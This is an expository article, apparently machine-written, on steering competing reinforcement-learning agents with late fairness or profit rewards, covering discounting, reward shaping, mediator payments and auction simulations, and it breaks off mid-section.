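# Steering Competing Reinforcement Learners with Sparse, Delayed Rewards

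## Competing learners, immediate payoffs and late rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. Researchers have used the method to play board games, manage energy use and bid for network capacity. In many such settings, several agents learn at once, each from its own reward, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

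Agents in that position can settle into behaviour that leaves them all worse off, even though each acts in its own interest. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Tan (2023), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Decision-Making*, police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves two years; if both confess, each serves five; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever the other suspect does, confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence, so both confess and serve five years each instead of two. Both confessing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

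Steering means changing agents' rewards so that they learn to produce an outcome the designer has chosen. This may be possible even when the designer cannot control the agents' actions directly. One proposal keeps the agents' ordinary payoffs and adds a rare, late reward, such as a fairness score at the end of a game. Whether this can work depends on what the late reward measures and whether the agents can connect it to their earlier actions.

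### Six bidders and a broker

Tan, Khalili and Karl (2022), in *Learning to Bid Long-Term*, simulated a small market that presents most of the difficulties of this problem. Six bidders sell their services to one broker. At each time step, the broker offers one job, the available bidders decide whether to compete for it and at what price, and the broker picks a winner using a score that combines price and service duration. The winner earns its price multiplied by the duration, and the bidders that competed and lost pay a fixed cost.

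Bidders' decisions in this market have consequences well beyond the current step. A winner's resources stay busy until the job ends, and it cannot bid again before then. Each bidder also has limited wealth, which caps the price it may bid. Payoffs increase this wealth, and costs, including a constant charge in every step, reduce it. A bidder that runs out of wealth takes a penalty and re-enters with the initial amount. The game ends after 150 steps, and all six bidders start over.

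The short-term reward is the payoff immediately after each action, and pursuing it can be a mistake. In an invented example, suppose a job pays 10 and occupies the winner for five steps, and a job worth 30 arrives at the next step. A bidder that takes the first job cannot compete for the second, but its short-term reward of 10 does not reflect that missed chance.

### What an agent maximises

An agent's policy is its rule for acting: in the auction, whether to bid and at what price, given what the bidder knows. The return is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, and the value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect from it under a given policy. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay:

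return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.2, a job worth 30 in the next step counts for 6 today, so the bidder takes the 10 available now. With γ at 0.9, the later job counts for 27, so waiting is better if the bidder is confident of winning it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with a discount factor near zero as short-sighted.

One step of delay costs little. The trouble comes from compounding, as the share of a reward's weight that survives various delays shows:

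| Delay in steps | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 150 | 0.05% | 22% | 86% |

A bidder in the first step of a 150-step game therefore values a reward at the end at about 22% of its face value with a discount factor of 0.99, and at about 0.05% with a discount factor of 0.95. To offset one unit of payoff given up in that first step, the final reward would have to be about 4.5 units at 0.99 and about 2,200 units at 0.95.

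Raising the discount factor γ gives late rewards more weight. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a task with a fixed end may use a γ of exactly 1, at which a late reward keeps all of its weight. It also notes that the discount factor is part of the objective, so changing it changes the problem. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), most algorithms that learn discounted values become less and less stable as γ approaches 1. A longer horizon does not always produce better behaviour either. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared horizons on three small grid worlds and found that the best one varied with the task. Agents that gathered scattered items did best with an effective horizon of 16 or 32 steps, although they had up to 5,000 steps to finish,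 while agents in a world of four rooms with one large jackpot did best at 128. These are toy tasks with five runs each, and a horizon of 32 steps was at least competitive in all three.

For tasks that go on indefinitely, an alternative is average reward, in which the agent compares each reward with its own long-run average and applies no discount. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) explains that the discounted sum, multiplied by (1 − γ), approaches the average as γ approaches 1. Tan and colleagues use average reward, so the percentages in the table describe a conventional discounted learner, not their bidders. With average reward, a reward of 1 in every 150-step game adds 1/150 to the agent's score per step, no matter how late in the game it comes. This removes the penalty for lateness but doesn't help the agent identify which of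 the 150 actions earned the reward.

### Many learners, each with a partial view

The usual formal model of such a market is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. In the auction, the state includes every bidder's wealth, which bidders are busy and for how long. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each agent independently learns a policy that maximises its own discounted reward. That objective doesn't include the group's outcome unless a designer adds it.

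Real bidders would not see the whole state. In the partially observable version of the game, each agent receives only its own observations and, in the formulation of *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), acts on its own history of observations, actions and rewards. A bidder in the market of Tan and colleagues knows its own wealth, its own valuation of the job, and public facts such as the number of bidders and the last final price, but not its rivals' valuations or how they choose their bids. If it suddenly starts to win, it cannot tell whether its pricing improved or its rivals ran short of wealth. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names this as one of the main problems with partial information, which makes it harder for an agent to attribute a reward to a particular action.

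The rivals are also learning, which makes the problem harder. A price that won last week may lose this week because a rival has adapted. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the moving-target problem. They also note that other agents add noise to each agent's reward. For methods that adjust a policy step by step in the direction that seems to raise reward, they cite a formal result that the probability of stepping in a correct direction falls exponentially as the number of agents grows.

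### Sparse, delayed and hard to trace

A reward is sparse if most steps carry none, and delayed if it comes long after the actions that earned it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticize the literature for often conflating the two. In the auction, rewards would be frequent but delayed if the broker paid for every job 150 steps after the bidder won it. If only one job in a hundred paid anything, but the broker paid for it immediately, rewards would be sparse but prompt. A single score at the end of each game is both sparse and delayed, and it has to reflect up to 900 decisions by six bidders over 150 steps.

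Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions produced a reward. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an action's effect can appear late, and both occur in the auction. The action may help only if the right actions follow it, as when a bidder saves wealth early and must then use it well, or the result may be settled early but the agent learns of it late. They observe that most methods rely on recency, giving more credit to actions closer to the reward. Recency is a poor guide for a fairness score that adds up payments over a whole game, because a job in step 3 moves the score exactly as much as an equally paid job in step 148. A learner that relies on recency will still give most of the credit or blame to the later job.

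Working out which agents produced a result is a separate credit assignment problem, which the survey by Pignatelli and colleagues explicitly excludes. When all six bidders receive the same fairness score, a bidder that held back is scored the same as one that took every job. Even with a perfect solution to the temporal problem, each bidder could identify when the decisive actions took place but not which bidders took them.

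### Measuring how the group does

Social welfare is the sum of payoffs over a stated set of parties, so a claim that it rose means little without specifying which parties were counted. Tan defines it as the sum over all agents, but the auction formulas in the same thesis add up only the bidders' payoffs. These two sums can change differently in a market where bidders sell to a broker. If all six bidders learned to ask twice the price for the same jobs, their total payoff would rise, but the broker would pay the entire increase, and the total over all seven parties would stay the same.

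Welfare is also silent about distribution, and for that Tan, Khalili and Karl borrow a measure from computer networking. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, proposed an index for amounts x₁ to xₙ:

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²))

It runs from 1/n, when one party takes everything, to 1, when all receive the same. If k of the n parties share equally and the rest get nothing, the index equals k/n, which gives it a convenient reading as the fraction of parties that the allocation favours. For six bidders:

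| Payments | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 60² / (6 × 600) | 1 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 40² / (6 × 400) | 0.67 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10² / (6 × 100) | 0.17 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6² / (6 × 6) | 1 |

The last row matters most for steering. Six bidders with 1 each score as well as six with 10 each, because the index does not depend on the total. Its inventors wanted this, so that a switch from dollars to cents would leave the score alone. As a target for learning agents it has an awkward consequence. Payments of 10, 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 score 0.93; cut every one of them to 1 and the score rises to 1, although each bidder is poorer. (If nobody receives anything, the formula divides zero by zero and the designer has to supply an answer.)

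The effect of one bidder's restraint on the index also depends on the other bidders. In the second row, four bidders win and two get nothing. If a winner gives up a payment of 1, the score falls from 0.667 to 0.665 when nobody picks it up, but rises to 0.698 when one of the two losers does. In this case, holding back helps only if the money reaches a loser, which the bidder holding back does not control. A bidder far ahead of all the others can raise the score by holding back even when nobody picks up the difference. If one bidder has 60 and the other five have 12 each, cutting the 60 to 50 raises the score from 0.56 to 0.63.

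Jain and colleagues did not specify which amounts their index should compare, only that none be negative. Payments from the broker meet that condition, but net payoffs may not, since a bidder that keeps losing still pays to join. Where parties have unequal claims, Jain and colleagues would first divide each party's amount by its claim. *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) objects that the index then always favours shares in proportion to demand, even in problems where proportional division is unsuitable. The objection seems right, and it means that a high score shows only that the chosen quantity is equal across parties.

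### A longer view or a different goal

Tan and colleagues trained their bidding algorithm, DRACO2, with two different rewards at the end of each game: the bidder's own accumulated payoff and Jain's index of the payments to all six bidders. Both are long-term rewards in that they arrive after many actions, but they have different effects.

A private long-term reward is the agent's own accumulated payoff. It corrects a bias towards earlier payoffs without changing the agent's goal. In the example of the two jobs, it helps the bidder pass over the 10 and wait for the 30. A social long-term reward measures the group's outcome, so an agent can do better on its own objective while earning less.

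Ignoring costs, a game with six bidders could end unequally, with one bidder collecting 60 and the other five collecting 12 each, or equally, with all six collecting 20. The total is 120 in both cases. Under a private reward, the leading bidder does better in the unequal ending, and making it more patient doesn't change that because it still counts only its own money. Jain's index is higher for the equal ending, at 1 against 0.56. The five trailing bidders also earn more in the equal ending, so the social reward has to change the incentives of whoever is ahead.

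Far-sightedness can still change how agents treat each other, since a patient agent has reason to avoid provoking retaliation. But the agent does this to protect its own future rewards, and a group of far-sighted agents may just compete more skilfully. Showing that agents learned to look further ahead therefore does not show that anyone redirected them.

### Four choices for the designer

Anyone who builds such a reward has to settle what it measures, who receives it, when it arrives and how much it weighs.

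The choice of measure determines what the agents can gain by changing. Total payoff would penalise outcomes where every agent earns little, but it would be 120 for both the equal and the unequal ending. Jain's index distinguishes those two endings but does not depend on how low payoffs are overall. Either measure can be computed from payments or net payoffs, with the broker included or excluded.

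Tan and colleagues give all six bidders the same fairness score. If that score were their only reward, the game would be what *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a decentralised partially observable decision process, in which all agents share one reward function and can therefore only cooperate. But the bidders also keep their private payoffs, so the game still mixes cooperation and competition. In an open market, a designer might be able to reward only some of the agents, and would then be asking those agents to hold back while the others did not.

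An earlier reward is discounted less and is easier to trace to the actions behind it, but the fairness measure limits how early the reward can come. The broker awards one job per step, so a fairness index computed after every step would be 1/6 whoever won, and the bidders would learn nothing from it. Fairness between bidders that take turns can only be measured over several rounds, so some of the delay is unavoidable.

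The late reward needs enough weight to exceed the payoffs it competes with. Suppose the designer multiplies the index by a weight w and adds it to the leading bidder's payoff. Without discounting, that bidder does better under the equal ending once w exceeds 90. If the payoffs arrive evenly over the 150 steps and the bidder discounts at 0.99, w has to exceed about 210 when valued from the first step. At 0.95 it has to exceed about 26,000, which would make the late reward far larger than everything else in the final steps. Instead of adding the two rewards, Tan and colleagues use the late reward to train a component that estimates how relevant each recent step was to it, and then scale the bidder's short-term payoffs by those estimates. Their reason is that the two kinds of reward can conflict, and adding them into one number hides how much each contributed.

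## What game theory proves about adding a reward

Adding a reward to a game can leave every agent's best choice unchanged. This is an advantage if the designer only wants to speed up learning, but the reward has failed if it was meant to steer competing agents away from an outcome that hurts them all. Proofs from game theory show in advance which added rewards leave the stable outcomes unchanged and which can change them. In some cases, they also give the smallest total reward the designer must give out to change those outcomes.

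### Rewards that cancel out

Reward shaping means adding rewards to those of the original task in order to change or speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of it that is safe for an agent learning alone. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look promising. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

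F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Over two steps, the extra rewards are worth γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) plus γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with each sign and drops out. The same happens at every later step, so after n steps only the two ends remain:

total extra reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task the first term shrinks to zero, and in a game that ends the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can take either of two routes to the end:

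| Potentials along the route | Extra rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 3, 0 | 1.4, −3.3, −3 | −4 |
| 4, 10, 0 | 5, −10 | −4 |

Both routes lose 4, so whichever was better before the shaping is still better.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, potential-based shaping changes an agent's return by the same amount whichever policy it chooses, so its best response stays the same. A Nash equilibrium is a set of mutual best responses, so the equilibria also stay the same, whether the designer shapes one agent or all of them. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based may alter the equilibria of some game.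 Such a reward may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged, for example because it is too small. According to *ARMS* (2026), a designer can also replace the rewards entirely in deterministic games and keep the equilibria, provided the new rewards rank every possible course of play in the same order as the old ones.

Shaping can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents in a short game. One agent first chooses between a safe branch, which ends in a reward of 9, and a risky branch, where the agents earn 10 if they then pick the same action and lose 10 if they do not. The agents reached the best outcome 72% of the time without shaping, and every time with potentials that favoured matching. When the potentials favoured mismatching, the agents always learned to take the safe 9, which is also an equilibrium of the original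 game. They learned to mismatch only when the experimenters gave a bonus of 30 for doing so, with no cancelling term.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* had already shown that a single learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are higher by each state's potential. Q-values are the running estimates that many algorithms keep of the return from each action in each state. A single agent can recover from bad starting estimates, which only slow it down. Among several learners, each agent's early choices change what the others experience, so different starting estimates can lead the group to a permanently different outcome.

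A designer could use the fairness of payments so far as the shaping potential. If the final potential were zero, the agents would get a fairness signal at every step, but the extra rewards would give them no net incentive to be fair. If the final potential were the final fairness score, the extra rewards would add up to γⁿ times that score, minus a constant. Apart from one step of discounting, this would give the agents the same incentives as a single fairness payment at the end, but with feedback throughout the game.

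### A share in the other agent's payoff

Making a new outcome stable takes a reward that does not cancel, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how large it has to be. Suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. As with the two suspects questioned by police, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Now the designer adds a social reward, w times the other agent's payoff:

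| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. Against a defector, it is at least as good when 5w ≥ 1 + w, or w ≥ 1/4. Below w = 1/4, the social reward is too small to change an agent's best choice, which is still to defect. Above w = 2/3, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. At w = 1, for example, each agent receives the sum of both payoffs, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

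When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. This gives equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, earning 0 and 5 respectively in the original payoffs. Compared with mutual defection, a social reward of moderate strength can therefore raise the total payoff from 2 to 5 while lowering Jain's fairness index from 1 to 0.5. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. At w = 0.5, each cooperates two-thirds of the time in that equilibrium.

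Delay raises these thresholds. If the social part arrives 150 steps after the action and the agent's discount factor is 0.99, the reward keeps 22% of its weight, and w has to be about 3 for cooperation to be dominant. A w of 1 would count for only 0.22, which is below 1/4, so both agents would defect as they would without the added reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, w would have to be about 1,460 for cooperation to be dominant. These thresholds apply only if the agent knows which of its actions earned the delayed reward.

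A fairness bonus works differently from a share in the other agent's payoff. Suppose each agent receives, on top of its own payoff, v times Jain's index of the two original payoffs. The index is 1 if both cooperate or both defect, and 0.5 otherwise. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + v and defecting yields 5 + v/2, so cooperating is at least as good once v reaches 4. Against a defector, cooperating yields v/2 and defecting yields 1 + v, so defecting is always better. A large enough fairness bonus therefore makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one however large the bonus is.

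The bonus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which an agent does better by cooperating only if the other agent cooperates too. With v = 10, an agent should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to do so. Larger bonuses lower this threshold towards 1/2, but it always stays above 1/2. Mutual defection therefore remains the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the safer one for an agent that is unsure what the other will do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with higher payoffs. The calculation covers a single round, and a score over many rounds would also rate taking turns as fair. Even so, it suggests that a fairness reward needs the private payoffs, or some measure of the total, to move the agents out of an equal but poor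 outcome, and in this game the private payoffs favour defection.

### Patience and cartels

Agents that meet again and again can cooperate without any social reward. Under a strategy called grim trigger, an agent cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects forever. An agent facing this strategy can earn 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ), or it can take 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

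3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ

which holds when γ is at least 0.5. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25. A private long-term reward could therefore produce this cooperation by making the agent more far-sighted.

By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can force on it. That minimum is 1 here, so the agents could sustain 3 each, or 4 for one and 1.5 for the other. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium at every discount factor, so patience makes more outcomes stable but does not determine which one the agents reach.

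Adding a reward may not help at all in a game with a known last round. If both agents know that round 150 is the last, neither can lose future cooperation by defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing done in round 149 can then affect round 150, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Grim trigger also requires each agent to see what the other did. A bidder that sees only the final price cannot always tell whether a rival broke an understanding or just valued the job differently.

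Grim trigger can sustain a cartel by the same arithmetic, with "cooperate" meaning keeping prices high and "defect" meaning undercutting. Two sellers that each earn 3 at the high price, 5 for a single round of undercutting and 1 in a price war can sustain the high price at any discount factor γ of 0.5 or more. If one of n equal sellers can take the whole market for one round by undercutting, and nobody earns anything afterwards, the high price holds when γ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.83 for six. Researchers have looked for this kind of collusion in pricing algorithms. Whether a cartel raises social welfare depends on whether the measure of welfare counts the buyers.

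### What an outcome costs

In a simulation, a designer can add any number to any agent's reward for free. If the agents belong to different owners, the reward may have to be real money. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) asked how little an outsider could spend to bring about a chosen outcome. The outsider can promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players must believe those promises, but it cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. The theory otherwise assumes only that the players avoid dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

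The price of an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from it alone. If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, each could gain 2 by defecting, so the price is 4 per round. The outsider promises 2 to each agent if both cooperate, and slightly more than 1 to an agent that cooperates while the other defects. If both cooperate, the outsider never has to pay the second reward. The social reward with w = 2/3 costs the same, since each agent receives two-thirds of the other's 3, which is 2. Over 150 rounds, the outsider pays the agents 600 in addition to the 600 they gain by cooperating.

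When the chosen outcome is already an equilibrium, no player gains by leaving it and the price is zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the price is zero only for equilibria. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast service worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and a service loses half its value if both choose it. Each agent wants to avoid the other, but either could end up with the fast service. The outsider promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and slow is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. The agents therefore choose different services, and the outsider pays nothing.

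This outcome is efficient but gives agent 1 more every time. If both agents randomised independently, neither would be favoured, but each would choose fast 80% of the time and earn only 3.6 on average because they would often choose the same service. A shared coin flip that assigns the fast service to one agent and the slow one to the other gives each an average of 5. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outsider with a device that recommends actions can also bring about such arrangements at no cost. A way to coordinate turns may therefore do more for fairness between competitors than a larger bonus.

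These zero-cost results assume that the outsider knows every player's payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that steering at zero cost is impossible in general when players have private information, such as a bidder's valuation.

### Steering agents that learn

Learning agents try bad strategies before ruling them out, and an outsider who has promised to pay for certain combinations of actions may have to pay while they do. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this costs in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, first circulated in 2023. In their setup, a mediator watches players repeat a game for T rounds and makes non-negative payments after each round. It aims to get the players to settle on a chosen equilibrium while its average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

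The only assumption about the players is that they are no-regret learners. A player's regret is the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight and what the player actually earned, with the mediator's payments included in both. A no-regret learner can make mistakes, but its average regret per round falls towards zero. Typical bounds on total regret grow with the square root of T, the number of rounds.

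A fixed total budget, however large, is not enough. The proof uses two players that both gain by choosing the same action, A or B, and a mediator that wants them to choose B. The players choose A whenever A is still an equilibrium after the mediator's offers. To stop them, the mediator has to offer more than half a unit for some other combination, and the players then choose a combination that earns them the payment. A mediator with a budget of 100 can do this at most 200 times. Afterwards the players choose A forever and have no regret, because A is the best reply to A. These players are a worst case, and others might stay at B after temporary payments, since B is also an equilibrium, but low regret alone does not guarantee it.

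A budget that keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds, is enough. Payoffs in this model lie between 0 and 1, and the mediator pays each player as follows, where α is a small bonus:

| What happens in the round | Payment to the player |
|---|---|
| Everyone plays the target | α |
| The player plays the target, but someone else does not | 1 + α |
| The player does not play the target | 0 |

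The payment of 1 covers anything a player could lose because others have deviated, so playing the target is always better by at least α. Each deviation adds at least α to a player's regret, so a player with low regret cannot deviate often. As deviations become rare, so do the large payments, and the mediator mostly pays α. A smaller α reduces the payments but lets players deviate more often. The best balance is an α near the square root of the average regret. Since the average regret shrinks as T^(-1/2), average payments and the distance from the target both shrink as T^(-1/4).

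Ignoring constants that depend on the game, the T^(-1/4) rate gives 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million, while total payments grow from about 1,000 to about a million. If the mediator has to compute the best equilibrium while steering, the rate in the same setting slows to T^(-1/6).

Payments that shrink toward zero per round can move learners between existing equilibria, but they cannot hold learners at a point that is not an equilibrium. For example, they cannot hold two agents at mutual cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because each agent would have earned 2 more in every round by defecting. To keep the agents' regret low, the mediator would have to keep paying the full amount that Monderer and Tennenholtz calculated.

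### When the designer sees only what happened

In a game with several moves, a strategy includes plans for situations that may never arise. An auctioneer sees a bidder's bids but not what the bidder would have bid after a different start. If the mediator can observe whole strategies, it can still achieve the rate of T^(-1/4) with a fixed limit on the payment per round. If the mediator sees only the moves the players made, Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on the payment per round works in every game, even if the players have zero regret.

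They show this with a stag hunt for n players, each choosing stag or hare. Most of the time, one randomly chosen player acts alone and earns 0.5 for hare or nothing for stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), all the players act in turn. They earn 1 each if all choose stag, but as soon as one chooses hare, the round ends and everyone gets nothing. Players cannot tell whether they are acting alone or with the others. The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose stag, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

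Suppose all the players choose hare. The mediator could pay a player that chooses stag when acting alone, but it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched to stag. To avoid this, it has to pay a player for choosing stag just before the next player spoils the round by choosing hare. The chance of reaching that point is only 1/(n(n + 1)), so the payment has to be at least n/2 to outweigh what the player gives up by not choosing hare. With enough players, the required payment exceeds any limit set in advance.

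The mediator can succeed if its payment limit grows with the number of rounds, T. It pays a small bonus when everyone follows the target. When someone doesn't, it pays a large amount to the players that did. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues prove sufficient, the large payment grows as T^(1/8) and the average payment shrinks as T^(-1/8). At that rate, cutting the average payment to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many at a rate of T^(-1/4). Convergence was much better in their experiments on games such as a simplified form of poker. A fixed limit of 8 or less was usually enough to bring the players exactly to the target, although they adjusted the bonus during play instead of using the settings from the proof.

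### Unknown learning rules and large populations

No-regret learning usually requires agents to process everything that has happened so far carefully. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) instead studies agents that revise their policies using only their current policies and current rewards. Its example is another stag hunt. Two hunters earn 5 each, two gatherers earn 2 each, and a gatherer paired with a hunter earns 4 while the hunter earns nothing. Hunting is worthwhile only if the other agent hunts at least two-thirds of the time, the same threshold as in the fairness game with v = 10. Agents that start too far below this threshold drift to gathering unless the designer adds rewards that move them above it.

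The designer in this model knows the game but not how the agents learn. It has a finite list of possible learning rules, which must include the true one, and a simulator for each. It gets one run of fixed length with the real agents and cannot reset them. The agents' reactions to earlier rewards help reveal which rule they follow, so Huang and colleagues look for a plan in which each reward depends on everything seen so far. They choose the plan with the best average score across the list, where the score measures how close the agents' final policies come to the goal, minus the payments along the way. If some plan can bring the agents close to the goal under every rule on the list, and the designer gives the goal enough weight relative to the cost, the chosen plan will also bring them close under every rule.

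Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they judge the agents' policies at the end of the run and do not require the goal to be an equilibrium. If the goal is an equilibrium, as mutual hunting is, the agents have no reason to leave it when the payments stop. Otherwise, the payments produce good behaviour only for the length of the run.

Tracking each agent becomes impractical when there are many. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses mean-field games, which describe a large population of interchangeable agents by the share in each state taking each action. The mediator doesn't know how the agents' actions change the state or what the agents earn without its payments. In each round it sees the population's overall behaviour and the path of one randomly chosen agent. It has to pay agents to explore so that it can learn about the game, and also guide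 them to the outcome it wants.

The total shortfall from that outcome grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Total payments exceed those of a baseline scheme by an amount that also grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The baseline scheme makes the target an equilibrium by cancelling out differences in what agents earn without the payments, and can itself be expensive. Widmer and colleagues also need a stronger assumption than Zhang and colleagues, which is that the agents have low regret over every stretch of time, not only over the whole run.

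### Where deep learners fall outside the theorems

Deep reinforcement learners use neural networks to represent their policies or value estimates. Theorems about equilibria still apply to the games they play, but do not guarantee that the learners will find an equilibrium. An agent can correctly treat the other agents as part of the environment while their policies are frozen, but Garrido-Merchán stresses that this stops being correct once they are all learning. *SAT-MARL* (2020) points out that, even apart from this problem, deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q-values, have no proven guarantee of optimality.

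*SAT-MARL* also departed from the theory of shaping by using a discount factor of 1 in the shaping rewards and 0.95 in most of the learning. The shaping terms then no longer cancel completely, and each state the agent visits leaves behind 5% of its potential, which acts as a small standing reward for being there. The effect appeared to be negligible in the paper's tests, but it might not be with large potentials. The early proofs also assume that potentials stay fixed during learning, a limitation that *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) addressed. For agents with partial information, Devlin and Kudenko had expected potentials based on observations to leave the equilibria unchanged, but warned that the agents might not converge if the potentials were poorly chosen.

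The steering theorems depend more directly on how the agents learn. Zhang and colleagues' mediator sets its bonus using a bound on the players' regret, and deep learners generally have no such bound. Huang and colleagues' agents keep only their current policies from one update to the next, whereas many deep learners also store past experience and reuse it in later updates. A designer could count that memory as part of the agent's state, but would then need a list of possible learning rules that is short enough to work with and certain to include the true one.

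The size of the game is another obstacle. In the sequential games of Zhang and colleagues, the mediator pays at the end of each play, much like a late fairness reward. Their bounds on payments grow with the number of possible endings. A game in which one player makes 150 choices between two actions has about 10^45 endings, and an auction with six bidders and many prices has far more. For such a game, the guarantee would become useful only after the agents had played more times than any computer could simulate.

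## Auction simulations that compare profit and fairness as the late reward

No theorem gives a usable guarantee for six neural-network bidders in a 150-step auction, so only experiments can show whether a late fairness reward steers them. Tan and colleagues ran separate simulations with two late rewards, accumulated profit and Jain's fairness index. Payments were more equal and the bidders' average payoff was higher with the fairness reward than with the profit reward. They conclude that a designer can influence these aggressive competitors "by simply replacing the profit-seeking goal with a fairness goal".

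If the claim is right, a designer can steer the bidders by sending one number per game, without private information from anyone. But the claim rests on very few runs, and it is hard to see from the algorithm why the fairness score should make the bidders fairer.

### Two auctions and three kinds of bidder

In the first-price reverse auction, the bidders are sellers and the broker is the buyer, which is why it is called "reverse". "First-price" means that the winner receives the price it asked for. Typical uses are long-term energy contracts and network capacity. A winning bidder that asks for a price b and serves for d steps earns b × d.

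In the second-price forward auction, the bidders buy and the broker sells. The highest bidder wins with bid b and pays the second-highest bid, p. All jobs last the same amount of time, and the simulation credits the winner with (b − p) × d.

The broker follows fixed rules in both games. This makes the bidders' behaviour easier to interpret, but the broker cannot react if they find a way to make it pay more. Hu, Han and colleagues instead built an environment in which the seller and the bidders learn at the same time, which is closer to an advertising platform that keeps adjusting its auctions.

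Each bidder uses one of three learning algorithms. The short-term bidder learns only from the payoff after each step. The curiosity bidder also receives the late reward and has extra networks that encourage it to explore. DRACO2 adds a network that estimates how much each recent step contributed to the late reward. In mixed markets, each algorithm controls two of the six bidders. In uniform markets, all six use the same algorithm.

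The broker can compute the fairness score from payments it handled itself, and the score doesn't reveal any bidder's wealth, valuation or strategy to the others.

### How a bidder chooses its bid

DRACO2 extends the short-term algorithm, and both choose bids by fictitious self-play. Each bidder maintains two strategies. One is its average behaviour, which a neural network learns to reproduce from records of earlier situations and bids. The other is a best response, the reinforcement learner's current estimate of what would earn most against these rivals. The bid combines them:

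action = (1 − η) × average behaviour + η × best response

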